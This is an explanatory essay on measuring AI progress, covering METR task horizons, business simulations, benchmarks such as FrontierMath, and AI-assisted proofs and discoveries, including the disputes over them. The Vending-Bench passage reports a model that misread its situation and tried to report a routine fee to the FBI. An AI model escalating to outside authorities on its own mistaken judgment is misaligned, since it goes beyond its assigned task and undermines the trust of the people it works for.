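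A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. Marcus describes one in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It took people almost 24 hours on average, but its 3,000-word specification is much more detailed than most product descriptions. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: a program scores all the answers, no task involves working with others, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, which goes too far, because the same tasks clearly separate weak models from strong ones. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

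METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models may be weaker at such work because training by trial and error works best when a program can check the answer.

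### Long tasks and long plans

A task can take a person many hours without requiring a plan that looks that far ahead. METR gives the example of debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Someone can do this for days by responding to the latest error, as long as they remember what they have already tried.

Some big jobs are not long tasks in METR's sense. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of the Bun port was like this, because copies of the model could fix thousands of compiler errors independently. That is how a model could do work that would have taken an estimated three years of engineers' time, although METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Sumner had made the overall plan and divided up the work.

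Running a business for a long time is a better test of consistency. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email, waits for deliveries and sets prices. None of these decisions is difficult, but every model had runs that went wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, decided that the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Such breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window alone would probably not prevent them.

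A later version of the test simulates a whole year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026, ahead of earlier models. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. More recent models may have come closer, but the test still shows how business differs from programming. A compiler reports a mistake within seconds, while the results of a bad order appear weeks later and also depend on the weather and season.

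### Results in ordinary work

AI companies have begun to publish how their own staff's agents perform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's research tasks, most of which involve code:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

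In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes figures like these as evidence that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. Agents succeed less than half the time on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's tests had already given a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. The comparison is not exact, since the lengths of OpenAI's tasks are estimates and METR's human testers did not know the projects beforehand. Someone who knows a project works faster, so a task that OpenAI rates at three hours might take METR's testers much longer. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but METR also expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. Success rates on OpenAI's tasks are also rising quickly, so Naam's argument is stronger about current ability than about the trend.

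Programmers' own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much time AI saves today.

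A larger study suggests that AI increases coding activity more than it increases the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Part of the gap may come from how people count activity, since agents can save their work in many small steps. But someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and judge whether it is ready. For the Bun port, people had done much of this beforehand, because the old program and its tests defined what the new one had to do.

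## Mathematical and scientific research by AI systems

Besides programming, Chollet's example of reasoning that deep learning could not do was applying the scientific method. A gardener might go through its parts like this:

1. Choose a question. Why do the tomatoes next to the wall grow best?
2. Form a hypothesis. The wall may keep them warm at night.
3. Design a test. Plant two rows away from the wall and heat one of them at night.
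4. Run the test.
5. Revise the hypothesis. If both rows grow equally well, perhaps the wall helps by blocking the wind.

An AI system can do some of these parts while people do the rest. Coding agents already run tests and revise their work, so there is more doubt about whether AI systems can do the first three parts. In mathematics, a proof takes the place of the experiment, and software can check many proofs and answers, so the evidence is clearest there.

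### Problems with known answers

In 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, so a program can check the answer. Epoch AI reported at the time that models solved less than 2% of the problems.

Tier 4 contains the hardest FrontierMath problems. When Epoch AI added this tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

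Mathematicians had chosen all these questions and already knew the answers. The models had to find and carry out a method for reaching each answer. That is a large part of research, but research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and whether they can be answered at all.

### Propose, score, keep the best

One way to work on problems with no known answer is to pair a model with an evaluator, a program that scores whatever the model suggests. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, works in a loop:

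1. A person writes a simple starting program and the evaluator.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and proposes a change.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. The software stores good programs, along with some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck, and goes back to step 2.

Six coins fit around a coin of the same size, all touching it. If the coins have a radius of 1, the centres of the outer coins must be 2 away from the centre of the middle coin and at least 2 away from each other. Six evenly spaced coins are exactly 2 apart, but seven would be only 1.74 apart and would overlap. Mathematicians also study how many spheres fit around a sphere of the same size in higher dimensions, and in 11 dimensions nobody knows the answer. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more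 than the previous record. Anyone can check it by computing the distances.

The evaluator has to be a program because the loop may need thousands of scores, and each score affects the model's next input. It should also reward partial progress, since the loop has nothing to build on if almost every attempt scores zero. And it has to measure the right thing. An evaluator that didn't check for overlaps would give a high score to a program that put all the coins in one place.

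This is close to the combination of network and search that Chollet favours for ARC puzzles. The model forms and revises hypotheses, but a person has already chosen the question and designed the test. Many questions don't allow such a test. For example, nobody can write a short program that scores a new drug for safety, because finding out whether a drug is safe takes years of trials.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

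For proofs, the evaluator is usually Lean, a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical arguments. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, recommends this check as a remedy for the unreliability of language models, since Lean accepts only valid proofs, however many wrong ones a model writes.

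Lean also lets researchers compare models on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked 68 that he considered interesting and difficult from the 652 still listed as open on a website that collects them. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and a time limit of 72 hours. A run on the whole set therefore costs at most $20,400.

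Of the five AI systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. This is far below the 97.6% that the same model also achieved, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and the model made only one cheap attempt at each. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so we can't infer from it how many AI would solve with more money.

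Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents its problem set as a way to add rigor to the use of Erdős problems, which had become a central but informal measure of AI's mathematical ability. The informal evidence includes ten solutions that OpenAI published in August 2026, two of them to Erdős problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI system produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, noted that OpenAI didn't mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the system solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

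Epoch AI notes in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that even a selected success can show that something is possible. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. An AI system made a significant contribution to this problem on its own, so AI can do such work at least sometimes.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

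OpenAI made a much bigger claim on 8 September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the friction inside a fluid, works against this. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official problem description contains four statements: the flow always stays smooth in A and B, and it can break down in C and D.

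An unreleased OpenAI model proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that keeps getting longer, thinner and faster. The total energy stays finite, but the speed doesn't. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describe who did what:

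- Choosing the question. OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried their new model on all the open ones. They gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others.
- Finding an approach. The proof relies heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built flows from infinitely many smooth layers that together break down, but the outside force this required was not smooth. The AI system found a way to keep the force smooth.
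- Working it out. About 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, about as much text as a million novels. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, on the order of ten thousand times the budget for one Erdős problem.
- Revising. When the agents solved an easier, related problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used a coding agent to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
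- Checking. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours.

The system therefore did the hardest mathematics itself, but people chose the problem, and two mathematicians had spent years developing the approach it used. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story.

The origin of some of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his statement that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on these sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before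 publication. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs are very different. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the training data.

### A correct theorem and a different proof

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code. It doesn't compare the code with the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the problem with a claim that is easy to check by hand, that

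x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof that factors a polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the correct value is 1. When asked to write the same argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code. To limit the size of one function and its derivatives (its rates of change), the written proof requires four additional derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, because it adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the two versions use different arguments and reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct but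 doesn't guarantee that the written proof is. They don't claim to have found an error in the written proof.

They also argue that faithfully translating every possible mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can always solve. But when they asked Astra to compare the two versions of the lemma with the extra derivative, it confirmed the discrepancy in under four minutes.

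Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) calls the discrepancy "unlikely to be fatal", and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs. Mathematicians have complained more about how little they can learn from the result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several accept that the 166-page proof is technically correct but find it extremely hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

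The result may also not be quite what the prize was meant for. Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems eligible only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money.

### The results that followed

More claims came quickly, and the amount of outside checking varies a lot. This was the position in late November 2026:

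| Result | Announced | Lean proof | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts by OpenAI's unreleased model | 6 October | For many of them | Varies |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Yes, about 1 million lines | Five physicists compared the code's statement with the problem |
| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Yes, about 17 million lines | Lean specialists checked the statement and the proof |
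| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Yes, but some numerical evidence is unreleased | None reported |

The 722 manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Experts have to check those by hand, which takes time. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presented its attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI had already written that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticized AI companies for flooding the field with barely readable papers and for keeping details of new results secret.

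OpenAI also announced on 26 October that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, and published the model's output for experts to examine. If the disproof holds, it is a reason for caution about the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, because those limits rest on a different conjecture that is also widely believed and unproved.

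Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces of physics. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI claims to have proved only the first part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists OpenAI chose said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which is still unpublished. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the second part and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

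The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs each completed an approach that people had begun. The proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can carry out very long and difficult arguments, but weaker evidence that these systems can find a new direction on their own.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function (the inputs for which its output is 0) all lie on a single line, apart from a known simple series. If this is true, the number of primes below any limit stays as close as possible to a well-known estimate. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros and found them all on the line, but this was not a proof because there are infinitely many.

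Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) describes his note on the proof, in which he says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he is not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense.

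Within a day, Lean's users and developers had certified the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical.
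4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages.

The third check rules out the most obvious way to be fooled, a valid proof of a slightly different statement. The fourth makes a software error an unlikely explanation, since the same error would have to occur in all the checkers. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence at 98% or 99%. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

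Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team has yet verified the pair's new Navier–Stokes paper.

### An enzyme system in a database

No program can verify a biological discovery in a day. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria.

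Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes (Scripps News, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, went through more than 200,000 genes and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

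People chose the general question, while the agents picked the lead and proposed that these pieces form a system. Human scientists then ran all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic says the first experiments suggest the system could be programmable, like CRISPR. But nobody knows what it does, and other scientists have not formally reviewed the results. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

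A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not published their findings. Anthropic describes Claude's key contribution as identifying the RNA molecules and the protein that go with the enzyme. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says that his team had identified them more than a year earlier. The team had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information.

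Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Claude used Mestre's work. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found what a specialist group had also found, which would be good evidence that it can recognize a promising lead. If Claude had learned of the finding from Mestre's group, the result would show little more than an ability to recall information. In either case, if Mestre's account is correct, scientists already knew of the system but had not published it.

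### Research that people have to judge

Much research produces neither a proof nor a score, so experts have to judge whether the result is good. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two trials of AI agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

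Two cases are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to convince with a different answer, though they also know best what a good answer requires. The failures fit METR's finding that models are weaker at work that requires judgment. Current agents seem better at running experiments than at deciding which experiment would answer the question.

In at least one contrary case, from August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported more success with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that study how to make other AI systems behave as people intend.
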